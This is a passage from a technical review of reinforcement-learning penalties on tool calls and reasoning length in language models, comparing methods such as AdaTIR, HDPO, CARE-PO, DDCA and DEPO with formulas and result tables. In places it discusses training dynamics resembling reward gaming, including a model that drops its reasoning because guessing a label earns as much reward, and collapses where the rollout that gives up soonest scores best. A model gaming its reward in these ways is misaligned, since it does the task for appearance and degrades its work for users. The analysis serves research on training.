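The penalty barely reduced the calls that look most useless, which are the ones it should have removed if tool calling were an exploit. On GSM8K, the 7B model solved 90.2% of problems without tools before any of this training, yet after EAPO it still made 1.01 Python calls per problem, against 1.08 after plain GRPO. Its searches fell by 28%, on questions where it scored only 12.2 without a search engine. Many of those searches must have been redundant, since scores went up. Removing the penalty also had little effect on competition maths,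 where calls rose from 1.03 to 1.06, but on HotpotQA they rose from 1.99 to 3.49.

When a model keeps making one routine Python call despite a penalty, the call looks more like a learned disposition than a shallow exploit. But the training set may simply have held few problems easy enough for the full penalty to apply. The tool-free rollouts also ran under a prompt that forbade tools, so the model could have learned to obey that instruction and to keep calling tools whenever it was absent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks lean towards hard problems, and that a proper test of overuse needs problems ranging from easy to hard.

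### A stricter charge for the first call

AdaTIR shows that the single Python call is not immovable. Fang and Sun trained the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models on maths with a limit of four calls, and their penalty rises along a sine curve:

penalty = λ × sin(π/2 × calls / 4)

The first tool call incurs 38% of the maximum penalty, the second adds 32%, the third 22% and the fourth 8%. The penalty therefore most strongly discourages making any call at all.

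The penalty applies only to correct rollouts, and only on questions that more than 20% of the group's rollouts solve. This threshold includes harder questions than the paper's word "simple" suggests. Four correct rollouts out of sixteen are enough to meet it, so only the hardest questions are exempt.

Fang and Sun also wanted to prevent a penalty from causing training to discourage a correct answer, as happened with the five-call rollout in the first example. They compute separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency, and cap the efficiency advantage in proportion to the accuracy advantage. With their settings, a correct rollout in a group that also contains failures keeps at least about a tenth of its accuracy advantage.

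| Test | 3B, outcome-only | 3B, AdaTIR | 7B, outcome-only | 7B, AdaTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5%, 1.19 calls | 87.1%, 0.22 calls | 91.0%, 0.83 calls | 92.8%, 0.02 calls |
| AMC 2023 | 60.2%, 2.02 calls | 58.0%, 1.35 calls | 74.7%, 1.44 calls | 72.3%, 1.02 calls |
| AIME 2024 | 26.3%, 2.52 calls | 29.2%, 1.63 calls | 33.8%, 2.02 calls | 37.1%, 1.45 calls |
| AIME 2025 | 24.2%, 2.58 calls | 23.8%, 2.01 calls | 27.1%, 2.01 calls | 27.3%, 1.57 calls |

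Penalising each tool call seems to remove the useless calls first. The 7B model made 98% fewer calls on grade-school problems but only 22% to 28% fewer on the AIME.

The reason is less clear, because the cap nearly removes the penalty on questions that every rollout solves. The accuracy advantage is zero in such a group, so the cap limits the efficiency advantage to about 0.0001, whereas ordinary GRPO with a flat penalty can produce an advantage of 1.41. Nearly all the pressure to make fewer tool calls must therefore have come from questions that the model sometimes failed. Fang and Sun trained on harder competition problems, so the model probably learned restraint there and carried it over to GSM8K.

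The penalty also removed some useful calls. Fang and Sun sorted the errors of both models, leaving out questions that both got wrong. On GSM8K, 91.6% of the AdaTIR model's errors came from not using a tool when one was needed, compared with 32.8% for the model without the penalty. These are shares of a small number of errors, and overall accuracy rose, so losing these calls did little harm.

The cap itself mattered in a smaller experiment with a 1.5B model and a limit of one call. Without the cap, calls on the 2025 AIME fell from 0.97 to 0.27 and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. Training also became unstable at around step 1,100. With the cap, calls fell to 0.70 and accuracy stayed at 26.7%.

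AdaTIR changed very little on search questions. A 3B model's searches per question fell from 1.00 to 0.95, while its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. The cut was largest (8%) on single-fact trivia and smallest (1%) on MuSiQue, where questions chain several facts. Fang and Sun suggest that most of these searches were needed. They evaluated both models after only 200 steps, because this kind of search training tends to break down beyond that point, with or without a penalty.

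### With tools forbidden

Fang and Sun then blocked every tool call. When a model tried to run code, it received a message that the budget was exceeded and an instruction to continue reasoning. With calls blocked, the AdaTIR model beat the outcome-only model by 4.8 points on the 2024 AIME. Fang and Sun conclude that the penalty had led the model to internalise reasoning it used to do in Python.

The result is evidence against the worry that a model trained to make fewer calls simply guesses more. But the comparison puts the outcome-only model at a disadvantage. It normally made about two calls per AIME problem, and with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, every program it writes but can't run leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. Comparing both with a model trained on the same problems without tools would show how much of the 4.8 points comes from better reasoning and how much from the outcome-only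 model wasting tokens on programs it can't run.

The test also doesn't show whether the habit was removed or only suppressed. Accuracy under a ban measures skill, and a model that can manage without Python could still use it again as soon as the ban ends.

### A separate score for tool use

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, object to mixing accuracy and tool use in one reward at all. Write the mixed reward as accuracy + α × economy. When α is small, the advantage works out as

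(accuracy − group mean) / standard deviation of accuracy + a term that shrinks with α

so the charge for calls disappears into the variation in accuracy. When α is large, the model drops calls it needs. Yan and colleagues conclude that a mixed reward cannot curb overuse.

That conclusion is too strong, because the algebra holds only for groups with both right and wrong answers. When every rollout succeeds, even a tiny α has its full effect, and the small penalty that Zeng and colleagues used did reduce overuse. A fairer criticism is that a mixed reward applies very uneven pressure, weak in some groups and strong in others.

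Their alternative, HDPO, gives each correct rollout a tool score of 1/(calls + 1), so a rollout with no calls scores 1, one with a single call scores 0.5 and one with two calls scores 0.33. It compares these scores among the correct rollouts only and adds the resulting advantage, weighted by 0.15, to the accuracy advantage. If fewer than two rollouts are correct, tool use doesn't affect the advantage. The two groups from the first section show the difference.

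| Rollout | Advantage with a flat charge of 0.1 | Advantage with HDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed group: 1 call, correct | +1.12 | +0.78 |
| Mixed group: 3 calls, correct | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Mixed group: 5 calls, correct | −0.07 | +0.43 |
| Mixed group: 0 calls, wrong | −1.57 | −1.73 |
| All correct: 0 calls | +1.41 | +0.25 |
| All correct: 1 call (two rollouts) | 0 | −0.05 |
| All correct: 2 calls | −1.41 | −0.15 |

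In the mixed group, every correct rollout now stays positive, and the failed rollout gets no benefit from making no calls. In the all-correct group, the pressure to make fewer calls is several times weaker. Accuracy dominates early in training, when few rollouts are correct, and the pressure to make fewer calls grows as the model improves.

Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, a model built on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct that answers questions about images with the help of Python, text search and image search. As an example of the reduction in tool use, they cite a fall from 98% with standard GRPO to 2% with HDPO. These figures come from two different trained models, and HDPO was used from the first step of reinforcement learning, so they don't show one model losing a habit.

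Metis's training data and system prompt also discouraged unnecessary tool calls. Before the imitation stage, Yan and colleagues removed worked examples whose questions the base model could solve without tools in all eight attempts, and used another model to filter out examples with pointless calls. The system prompt tells Metis to answer directly when it can.

HDPO also beat standard GRPO on accuracy, by 1.1 to 3.1 points across five benchmarks. Raising the weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that the model had begun to skip calls it needed. They may be right, but chance could explain much of the variation on V* Bench, a test of fine visual detail, where the scores were 88.7, 88.0, 91.1 and 87.4 as the weight rose from zero.

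Tool calls disappeared almost entirely, so it is hard to say which ones stopped first. Qwen3-VL-8B already scored 86.4% on V* Bench without tools, so most calls there could not have helped much. Yan and colleagues describe cases where Metis still searched, for instance to identify a painting it didn't recognise, but they chose those cases as illustrations. Call rates on questions that can't be answered without a tool would be better evidence.

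### A budget fixed before training

CARE-PO does not use the model's own rollouts as a standard of comparison at all. Ye and colleagues first analysed 221 attempts at GAIA questions by the 9B and 27B Qwen3.5 models. A language-model judge reviewed each call and marked 68% as possible to delete or merge with a neighbouring call.

The most common wasted calls returned nothing new, such as those that checked a fact already confirmed. Repeats of an earlier call were rarer, but 68% of the attempts that contained one ended in a wrong answer, compared with 42% of those with an uninformative call. The error rate was highest, at 74%, in attempts where the model ignored a useful lead and searched elsewhere, a failure that a simple call count doesn't capture.

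To set a budget, a judge model takes a successful attempt from an existing dataset, reduces it to the essential steps, and counts them. It also lists the pieces of evidence those steps have to uncover. The budget then stays fixed throughout training. The reward is

reward = value × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))]

u = charged calls / budget + share of the evidence not found

The value is 1 for a correct answer. A wrong answer earns partial credit, up to 0.3, for evidence the model found. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice in u. The tanh function ranges from −1 to +1, so the bracket always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A correct answer therefore scores at least 0.5, and a wrong one at most 0.45.

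With the steepness γ set to 1, the reward for a correct rollout that makes five calls, finds all the evidence and repeats no calls depends on the question's budget. On a question with a budget of 3, u is 1.67 and the bracket is about 0.71, which cuts the reward by nearly a third. On a question with a budget of 10, u is 0.5 and the bracket is about 1.23, which raises the reward.

The steepness of the penalty depends on an effort tag in the prompt. Under the low tag, the model should make fewer calls, and under the high tag it can make extra ones where they are likely to help. Near the budget, a call is penalised 2.25 times as heavily under low as under high. With a budget of three calls, making five scores 0.62 under low and 0.79 under high. In training, 40% of rollouts had the low tag, 40% had the high tag, and 20% had no tag.

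Ye and colleagues applied this penalty to released Qwen3.5 models that already overused tools, so it was meant to correct an existing habit. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so removing the added weights would bring the old habits back.

### The 27B collapse

Ye and colleagues ran CARE-PO and OTC-PO at each model size with the same learning rate and number of steps. At 27B, OTC-PO training collapsed, and the model's tool calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after step 300 of 500. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, the model again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training questions also fell. The OTC-PO scores for this size come from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

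A model that has stopped calling tools is unlikely to start again on its own. At 0.01 calls per rollout, at most about 8% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a call. In the other groups, GRPO can't compare calling with not calling, even if a search would have found the answer.

One of CARE-PO's two defences is the penalty for missing evidence. A correct guess with no calls has u = 1 and scores 1, whereas a correct rollout that finds all the evidence in two calls on a budget of 3 scores 1.16. A wrong answer with no calls scores 0. Suppose the four failed rollouts from the start of this section had a budget of 3 under the high tag and found the shares of the evidence shown here.

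| Calls, all four wrong | Evidence found | Advantage with a flat charge | Advantage if only correct answers pay | Advantage with CARE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | +1.43 | 0 | −1.55 |
| 2 | Half | +0.39 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 4 | All | −0.65 | 0 | +1.01 |
| 5 | All | −1.17 | 0 | +0.73 |

The rollout that made no attempt now ranks last, and the four-call rollout ranks first because it found as much as the five-call rollout with one fewer call.

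The other defence is to add an extra member to every group, the successful attempt from which the judge derived the budget. These attempts averaged 10.5 calls on budgets that averaged 4, so they typically score little more than 0.5. When the model is doing well, that score is below the group mean. Ye and colleagues never let the extra member's advantage fall below zero, so its own steps then have no effect. When most rollouts fail, its score is above the mean, and training on it moves the model back towards searching.

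With both defences in place, the 27B model levelled off at about three calls per rollout over 1,000 steps, and fewer than 1% of rollouts made none. It's unclear which defence prevented a collapse. Ye and colleagues tested removing the missing-evidence penalty on the 9B model, where even OTC-PO hadn't collapsed, and calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00. They didn't test removing the extra attempt. It's also unclear whether size explains why only the 27B baseline collapsed, because that model trained at a higher learning rate (0.00001) than the 4B and 9B models (0.000006).

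### Low and high effort on GAIA

| Model | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low | CARE-PO, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 28.1%, 4.14 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

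"Untrained" here means the released model before this extra training. The high setting always makes more calls than the low one, but it gives better answers only at 9B. At 4B the extra 2.6 calls don't improve the answers, and at 27B the low setting gives better ones.

Prompting the model to make fewer calls was much less effective than training it to. With the low tag, the untrained 9B model made 7.01 calls instead of 8.26 and lost about three points of accuracy. When Ye and colleagues instead wrote a call budget into its prompt, it made 8.50 calls, slightly more than the original 8.26, and its accuracy dropped to 35.4%.

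Even without a tag, the trained model made 4.29 calls, about half as many as before training. A fifth of the training rollouts also had no tag, so this result is little evidence of how the model would behave in a condition it hadn't seen in training.

### Which calls went first

CARE-PO offers the most direct evidence, because the judge labelled every call that the 9B model made on GAIA before and after training. Of the calls that disappeared at the low setting, 58% were repeats, 20% added nothing new and 21% were necessary. Before training, the judge had marked about 39% of calls as necessary. Combined with the average call counts, these shares imply that training removed roughly three-quarters of the useless calls and just under a third of the necessary ones.

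The penalty reduced useless calls faster than useful ones, but it reduced both. This is evidence against a pure misjudgement, which would have cut both equally. The labels come from a language model that had seen the reference answer, which makes a call look more dispensable than it would to a model still searching. The labels are more reliable for repeated calls. A mechanical test found 1,307 near-identical calls, and the language model had labelled 97% of them as repeats.

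At the low setting, more than half of the reduction in calls came from the model reaching the 20-call limit less often. The untrained 9B model reached it in 15.6% of its attempts, often while repeating the same search, and nearly all of those attempts ended in a wrong answer. After training, the share fell to 1.4%. A loop that ends in a wrong answer gets no reward even when only the outcome is rewarded, so it doesn't fit the idea of an exploit well. It looks more like a response that each failed search triggers again.

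Loops account for only part of the drop in calls. A reward based only on the answer does not penalise calls on questions the model already gets right. When each call was penalised, calls still fell by 57.5% on the 37 questions that the model answered correctly in every run both before and after training.

### Where the cut went too deep

On the four held-out sets of search questions, the 27B model made 35% as many calls as before at the low setting, and its accuracy didn't change significantly at either setting. The 4B model made 48% as many calls as before. Its accuracy didn't fall significantly on any set, and at the high setting it rose on three.

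The 9B model made only 23% as many calls at the low setting, and it lost accuracy on all four sets at both settings. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at the low setting and to 70.4% at the high one. Bamboogle is a set of two-step questions written so that a search engine won't return the answer directly. The model's accuracy there, estimated from the published scores, was about 43% at the low setting, where it made half a call per question, and about 61% at the high setting, where it made 1.2.

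Ye and colleagues explain that most of these questions need only two facts, so the model had few unnecessary calls to cut before it began cutting necessary ones. Their choice of training questions may have made this worse. They kept only questions where the successful attempt used at least twice the budget, with budgets of 3 to 5, so the model never trained on a question where every call was needed. The reward also keeps rising as calls fall below the budget, and by the end of training, the 9B model's successful rollouts averaged 2.16 calls on questions with a budget of 3. Nothing obvious in this training would keep the model from dropping below two calls on a question that needs both.

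## What happens when reasoning length is penalised or pruned?

A length penalty works much like a tool-call penalty, except that it counts reasoning tokens and each one adds very little. Useless tokens are harder to identify than searches that return nothing new. Reasoning lengths also vary far more than call counts, from a few hundred tokens on a grade-school problem to more than 10,000 on the AIME. Most studies of these penalties start with models that already reason at length, so the penalties are meant to correct an existing habit.

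### A fixed price per token

The basic reward for a correct answer is

reward = 1 − γ × length

where γ is a small number, and a wrong answer earns 0. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trace the trouble with this reward to two faults. Take four rollouts for one question, with γ at 0.0001. Two are correct, at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and two are wrong.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus group mean, if length is free | Reward minus group mean, with the penalty | After GRPO's division by the standard deviation | With the remedy described below |
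|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens, correct | 0.8 | +0.50 | +0.45 | +1.26 | +0.71 |
| 4,000 tokens, correct | 0.6 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.62 |
| Wrong (two rollouts) | 0 | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.98 | −0.67 |

Peng and colleagues call the first fault dilution of the length baseline. The correct answers average 3,000 tokens, so the 2,000-token answer is short and should gain from the comparison. But the wrong answers score zero whatever their length, which pulls down the average. With half the rollouts correct, the penalty treats 1,500 tokens as the normal length, so the 2,000-token answer counts as 500 tokens too long and drops from +0.50 to +0.45.

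Standard GRPO undoes much of this by dividing by the standard deviation. If both correct answers had 3,000 tokens, the rewards would be 0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0, and the division would give advantages of +1 and −1, the same as with no length penalty. Dilution matters more in algorithms that skip the division, such as RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others.

The second fault is that γ does not adjust to a question's difficulty. A correct answer of 12,000 tokens, about the average on the AIME for one of their models, would score −0.2 at this γ and rank below a wrong one. On an easy question, correct answers of 500 and 600 tokens differ in score by only 0.01. Peng and colleagues conclude that a fixed γ is too harsh on hard questions and too lenient on easy ones. However, as with tool calls, GRPO's division gives even a tiny penalty full weight on easy questions.

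Their remedy, DDCA, computes separate advantages for accuracy and length. It compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the length advantage by the share of rollouts that are correct, so length has little effect on hard questions. The last column of the table uses a length weight of 0.2, the smallest they tested.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, was trained further on 2,470 past competition problems. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty.

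| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 tokens | 85.0%, 4,662 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 tokens |
| RLOO, length free | 85.1%, 1,921 | 86.1%, 4,166 | 25.0%, 11,202 |
| GRPO, fixed penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 84.3%, 3,069 | 23.3%, 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 86.2%, 3,248 | 26.5%, 9,616 |

The fixed penalty hurt accuracy most on the easiest test, GSM8K. It shortened answers there by 75%, and accuracy was nine points lower than in the run with no length penalty. On the AIME, the gap was 1.7 points, or about half a problem out of thirty. This pattern is the opposite of the predicted mismatch and is consistent with the point about the division.

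The evidence on dilution is also mixed. When Peng and colleagues put wrong answers back into DDCA's length comparison, MATH-500 answers grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens with no loss of accuracy. In their theory, dilution penalises correct answers too heavily, but here it meant that training shortened answers less.

DDCA itself shortens answers with little loss of accuracy. The abstract's figure of about 60% fewer tokens on GSM8K comes from a second model, DeepScaleR, whose answers fell from 1,700 tokens to 672 while accuracy stayed at 86.9%. On the AIME, DeepScaleR wrote 26% fewer tokens and its score fell from 31.1% to 29.8%.

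### Penalties that depend on other answers or on absolute length

An earlier design, from Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), also measures length against other correct answers to the same question. A correct answer earns

reward = 1 − α × sigmoid((length − mean length) / standard deviation of length)

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, classes this as the simplest form of length penalty. A shorter correct answer always beats a longer one, and every correct answer beats a wrong one as long as α is below 1.

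Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, object that standardising hides the actual lengths. Answers of 7,000 and 10,000 tokens get the same treatment as answers of 300 and 600, although the longer pair probably comes from a question that needs the work. Their powered length penalty gives a correct answer

reward = 1 + α / √length

With α at 4, the reward differs by 0.068 between answers of 300 and 600 tokens, but by only 0.008 between answers of 7,000 and 10,000. Training switched from GRPO to RLOO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnified these small differences and made answers shrink too fast.

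They trained only on GSM8K questions, with a limit of 2,000 tokens. For the 7B DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, the results were:

| Test | Before | Arora and Zanette's penalty | Powered penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.6%, 1,629 tokens | 89.2%, 226 tokens | 90.1%, 218 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.4%, 4,141 | 90.7%, 2,329 | 91.3%, 1,906 |
| AIME 2024 | 54.7%, 12,816 | 48.7%, 9,721 | 55.7%, 9,056 |

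The powered penalty cut 87% of the tokens on the easiest test and 29% on the hardest. The paper's results for a 1.5B model are less trustworthy because they combine two settings of α. The GSM8K and AIME figures come from a run with α at 5, but the MATH-500 figure of 85.1% comes from one with α at 2. With α at 5, MATH-500 accuracy was 81.9%.

A stronger penalty lowered scores more on the harder benchmarks. With α at 10, the 7B model lost 5 points on GSM8K, 13.5 on MATH-500 and 12.4 on the AIME.

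### Pruning

Pruning methods aim to trim a model's existing reasoning. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, first sampled 12 or 16 solutions to each of 5,000 maths problems, then trained on those samples with the reward

reward = (average original length / length) − 1 + 2 × (correctness − original accuracy)

An answer half as long as the model's original average gains one point. The length term also applies to wrong answers, so a wrong answer less than a third of the average length outscores a correct answer of average length. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this would encourage guessing. Here the samples came from the original model before training, so the model could not start guessing during training and be rewarded for it, which is probably why accuracy held up.

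Luo and colleagues compared this with plain fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own two shortest correct solutions to each problem.

| Model and test | Before | Imitating the shortest solutions | O1-Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1-7B, GSM8K | 89.2%, 530 tokens | 89.9%, 497 tokens | 91.4%, 343 tokens |
| Marco-o1-7B, MATH | 73.8%, 1,156 | 73.6%, 1,076 | 77.5%, 657 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GSM8K | 95.1%, 777 | 95.7%, 717 | 96.5%, 534 |
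| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH | 90.6%, 2,191 | 90.4%, 2,031 | 91.0%, 1,385 |

Imitation shortened answers by about 6% on average, compared with 35% to 41% for O1-Pruner. These tests are all easier than the AIME. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, later applied O1-Pruner's length term to a 14B model and tested it on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The length term saved no tokens, and accuracy was 40.4% with it and 44.2% without it.

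*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shortens reasoning with a token limit rather than a length term in the reward. Any answer still unfinished at the limit gets zero reward, and the limit tightens over several rounds of training. This halved the length of a 1.5B model's reasoning on the 2024 AIME, with a 2% drop in performance. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a 4,000-token version cut the same model's tokens by 32% on GSM8K and 27% on the 2025 AIME, and accuracy rose on both. Most GSM8K answers were already well under the limit, so much of the saving there must have carried over from harder problems.

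*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that training under a 4,096-token limit shortened answers even before any length penalty was added. Runs described as having no length penalty may therefore still penalise answers that reach the limit.

### How accuracy collapses

Many of these results come from a single checkpoint, and the choice of checkpoint can decide whether a penalty looks like a success. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps under a range of rewards and tested it every 200. One reward was

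reward = correctness − 0.3 × length / maximum length

which charges right and wrong answers alike. After 400 steps, the model wrote 41% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and had lost only two points of accuracy. After 1,200 steps, its answers averaged 561 tokens, down from 5,553. Accuracy had fallen from 88.8% to 68.0%, and the model solved none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems.

All eight methods that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers collapsed. As with tool-call penalties, this happens because when every rollout fails, the one that gave up soonest gets the best score. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages from shrinking as the lengths in a group converge, so the pressure to be brief continues. Lee and colleagues argue that the advantages grow without limit, but they can't exceed about 3.9 in a group of 16.

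The paper's printed formula for some of the eight methods also rewards wrong answers for being longer, which is the opposite of what its derivation assumes. The reward above is unambiguous, so its collapse is the clearest evidence.

Exempting wrong answers from the length penalty helped but didn't reliably prevent accuracy loss. Lee and colleagues trained a model twice with a bonus for short correct answers, changing only the random seed. One run ended at 59.6% accuracy with 591 tokens. The other, which they count as stable, kept 84.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 59% fewer tokens. But its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a harder test, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, a loss that mostly didn't show up on MATH-500.

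The paper's own method, ACOER, compares the length of each correct answer with a moving average of recent correct answers' lengths. It raises the bonus slowly while accuracy holds and cuts it faster when accuracy drops. After 1,200 steps, the model used 79% fewer tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems, with accuracy unchanged at 97.7%. On the hardest, it used 53% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. OlympiadBench accuracy stayed at 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens, so the loss did not extend to all hard problems.

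Song and colleagues describe a slower failure, in which once responses pass a certain length, the penalty begins to dominate and accuracy gradually falls. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that direct length rewards led to longer answers instead of shorter ones, and to text that repeated in cycles.

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute the lost accuracy to poor optimisation. Using a plain token limit, with changes such as normalising rewards over the whole batch, they cut output by more than 70% and achieved higher accuracy than earlier methods. The two seeds partly support this explanation, since the same reward led to very different outcomes. But eight collapses out of eight, under identical training conditions, suggest that the form of the penalty also matters.

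A model with little excess reasoning has little to gain from length penalties or pruning. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a length penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, which wrote only 78 tokens per GSM8K answer before training. Fifty training steps with the penalty cut answers to 29 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The penalty was steep. At 0.005 per token, it would have cancelled the entire reward for a 200-token answer.

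Ordinary models can still reason for longer than a particular task needs. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a length penalty on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shortened its reasoning and improved its accuracy in a test of finding flaws in stories.

### Reasoning that disappears

The DeepSeek-R1 models write their reasoning in a marked block before the answer. In tests by Ling and colleagues, the original model did so on every question. After training with the powered penalty, it wrote the block in 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K, 162 of 500 on MATH-500 and all 30 on the AIME.

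Ling and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can tell which questions are simple enough to answer without thinking. But GSM8K was also the only source of training questions. Suppression could also explain why the block disappeared where the penalty had applied and survived on the questions least like those in training. Testing the model on hard questions written in the style of GSM8K and easy ones in the style of the AIME would help distinguish the two explanations.

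A model may still work through the problem when the block is missing. In an example from Ling and colleagues, the trained model writes out both sums, but uses 54 tokens instead of 265.

Reasoning can also disappear without a length penalty. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes models trained to label text where the right label is partly a matter of judgement. Guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as reasoning about it, so after about 70 steps the reasoning shrank towards zero, as one would expect of a shallow exploit. A model from another family, Mistral, improved consistently under the same kind of training, so the result isn't universal.

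Some tasks need only very short reasoning. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts a shopper's next search from past behaviour. Training compared lengths only among outputs that had passed a quality check. Median reasoning fell to 14 tokens, against 62 for a model trained on quality alone, and the quality score rose from 73.2% to 78.6%. The full reward also included other quality terms, so brevity may not have caused the improvement.

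### Which checks disappear?

Total length can't show whether a model has dropped its useless re-checks or all of them. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, come closest to measuring this. They trained a judge model to find the sentence where a correct rollout first reaches the right answer. Their method, DEPO, then reduces the credit for the reasoning that follows by multiplying its advantage by

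1 − 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.5 × K))

where K is the number of redundant steps. One re-check lowers the credit to 80% and five lower it to 54%, but it never drops below half. Training therefore still reinforces the re-checks in a successful rollout, only less than the work that found the answer. DEPO also has a length penalty, and Tan and colleagues tested each part alone on a 7B distilled model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Re-checks after the answer | MATH-500 | Re-checks after the answer |
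|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced credit and length penalty | 52.7%, 6,580 tokens | 5.2 | 94.4%, 2,318 tokens | 1.6 |
| Reduced credit only | 52.1%, 6,962 | 5.1 | 94.8%, 2,953 | 1.7 |
| Length penalty only | 50.4%, 7,002 | 6.8 | 93.8%, 2,620 | 3.1 |

On MATH-500, the length penalty alone gave shorter answers than reduced credit alone but left nearly twice as many re-checks, so the tokens it removed must have come largely from other parts of the reasoning. A plain length penalty therefore doesn't seem to target the checks that are easiest to do without.

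The full method roughly halved redundant re-checks compared with standard GRPO. But these checks are redundant only in hindsight, since it isn't clear beforehand whether a re-check will confirm a correct answer or fix a wrong one. Tan and colleagues didn't count how often re-checks fixed wrong answers. DEPO scored 2.3 to 2.8 points below GRPO on the two AIME tests, which is consistent with losing some useful checks, but each gap amounts to less than one problem.

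Song and colleagues penalise steps instead of tokens. They split the reasoning at certain keywords, sort the segments into five groups by length, and compare the number in each group with the numbers from other rollouts for the same question. They weight short segments up to 20% more than long ones because failed attempts contained more short segments.

Reasoning averaged 27 segments without a penalty and 21 with this one. Under two token-level penalties, it averaged 52 and 142 segments, most of them short. A penalty on tokens can therefore increase the number of steps it was meant to discourage.

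The segment penalty, though, reduced average length only from 3,513 to 3,477 tokens, with accuracy almost unchanged. On Omni-MATH, answers were 5% shorter and accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.6%, but on MATH-500 they were 13% longer and accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.4%. The starting model averaged just 2,116 tokens, so the penalty mainly limited growth that reinforcement learning would otherwise have added.

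Penalising the words that introduce re-checks gives better results. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), this penalty shortened a model's reasoning by 9% on average across five tests, and by 23% in a version compressed to low precision. Accuracy rose by about two points in both. Penalising random tokens had little effect, so these words seem to control length, and many of the steps they introduce were unnecessary.

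Questions a model solves only some of the time are the most useful for finding out which checks matter. *To Think or Not to Think* found that in Qwen3 models, reasoning length affected accuracy mainly on questions the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct answer and fell when reasoning was much shorter or longer. A penalty that removed only useless checks would keep reasoning near that length on these questions and shorten it on questions the model always solves.

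### Does fast shortening mean a shallow habit?

Models can learn to shorten their reasoning with very little training. Each run by Ling and colleagues used 3,200 grade-school questions and took about two hours. Tan and colleagues made a single pass through about 40,000 problems, and response length fell during training from roughly 6,500 tokens to 3,600. This speed might suggest that the habit is a shallow exploit.

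The history of these models is evidence against that. They learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They had no reinforcement learning of their own before the penalty, so they had never been trained on a reward that left length unconstrained, though such a reward may have made DeepSeek-R1 verbose. The penalty still shortened their reasoning within two hours, which suggests that a learned disposition can be easy to override.

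How quickly answers shorten also depends as much on the training as on the habit. In the two runs by Lee and colleagues that differed only in random seed, MATH-500 answers had shrunk by 16% after 400 steps in one and by 50% in the other. In the work by Luo and colleagues, the habit seemed hard to change when the model imitated short solutions, but easy to change when a reward compared short solutions with long ones.

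Useful reasoning can disappear just as quickly. In fifty steps, the Llama model's token count fell by more than 60% and its accuracy fell by a third. A fast drop in length therefore doesn't show that the lost reasoning was only a shallow habit.

Reasoning may shorten quickly partly because a few early choices control much of the text. A model that skips its reasoning block avoids hundreds of tokens through one decision, and training can make that decision more likely while leaving mostly unchanged what the model would have written inside the block. If so, both a shallow exploit and a suppressed disposition would produce fast shortening, and the retraining test would be a better guide than speed to which one occurred.

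## Do thinking budgets and off switches stop the reasoning or move it?

A plain length penalty makes a model briefer on every question. Developers also build controls that work request by request: a token budget in the prompt, a switch that turns the reasoning block off, or an option that lets the model choose how much to reason. Whether the reasoning stops or moves into the answer depends largely on which tokens were counted in training. If training only required an empty reasoning block, the model can do the same work in its answer, which wouldn't reduce a penalty on every token.

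### A budget in the prompt

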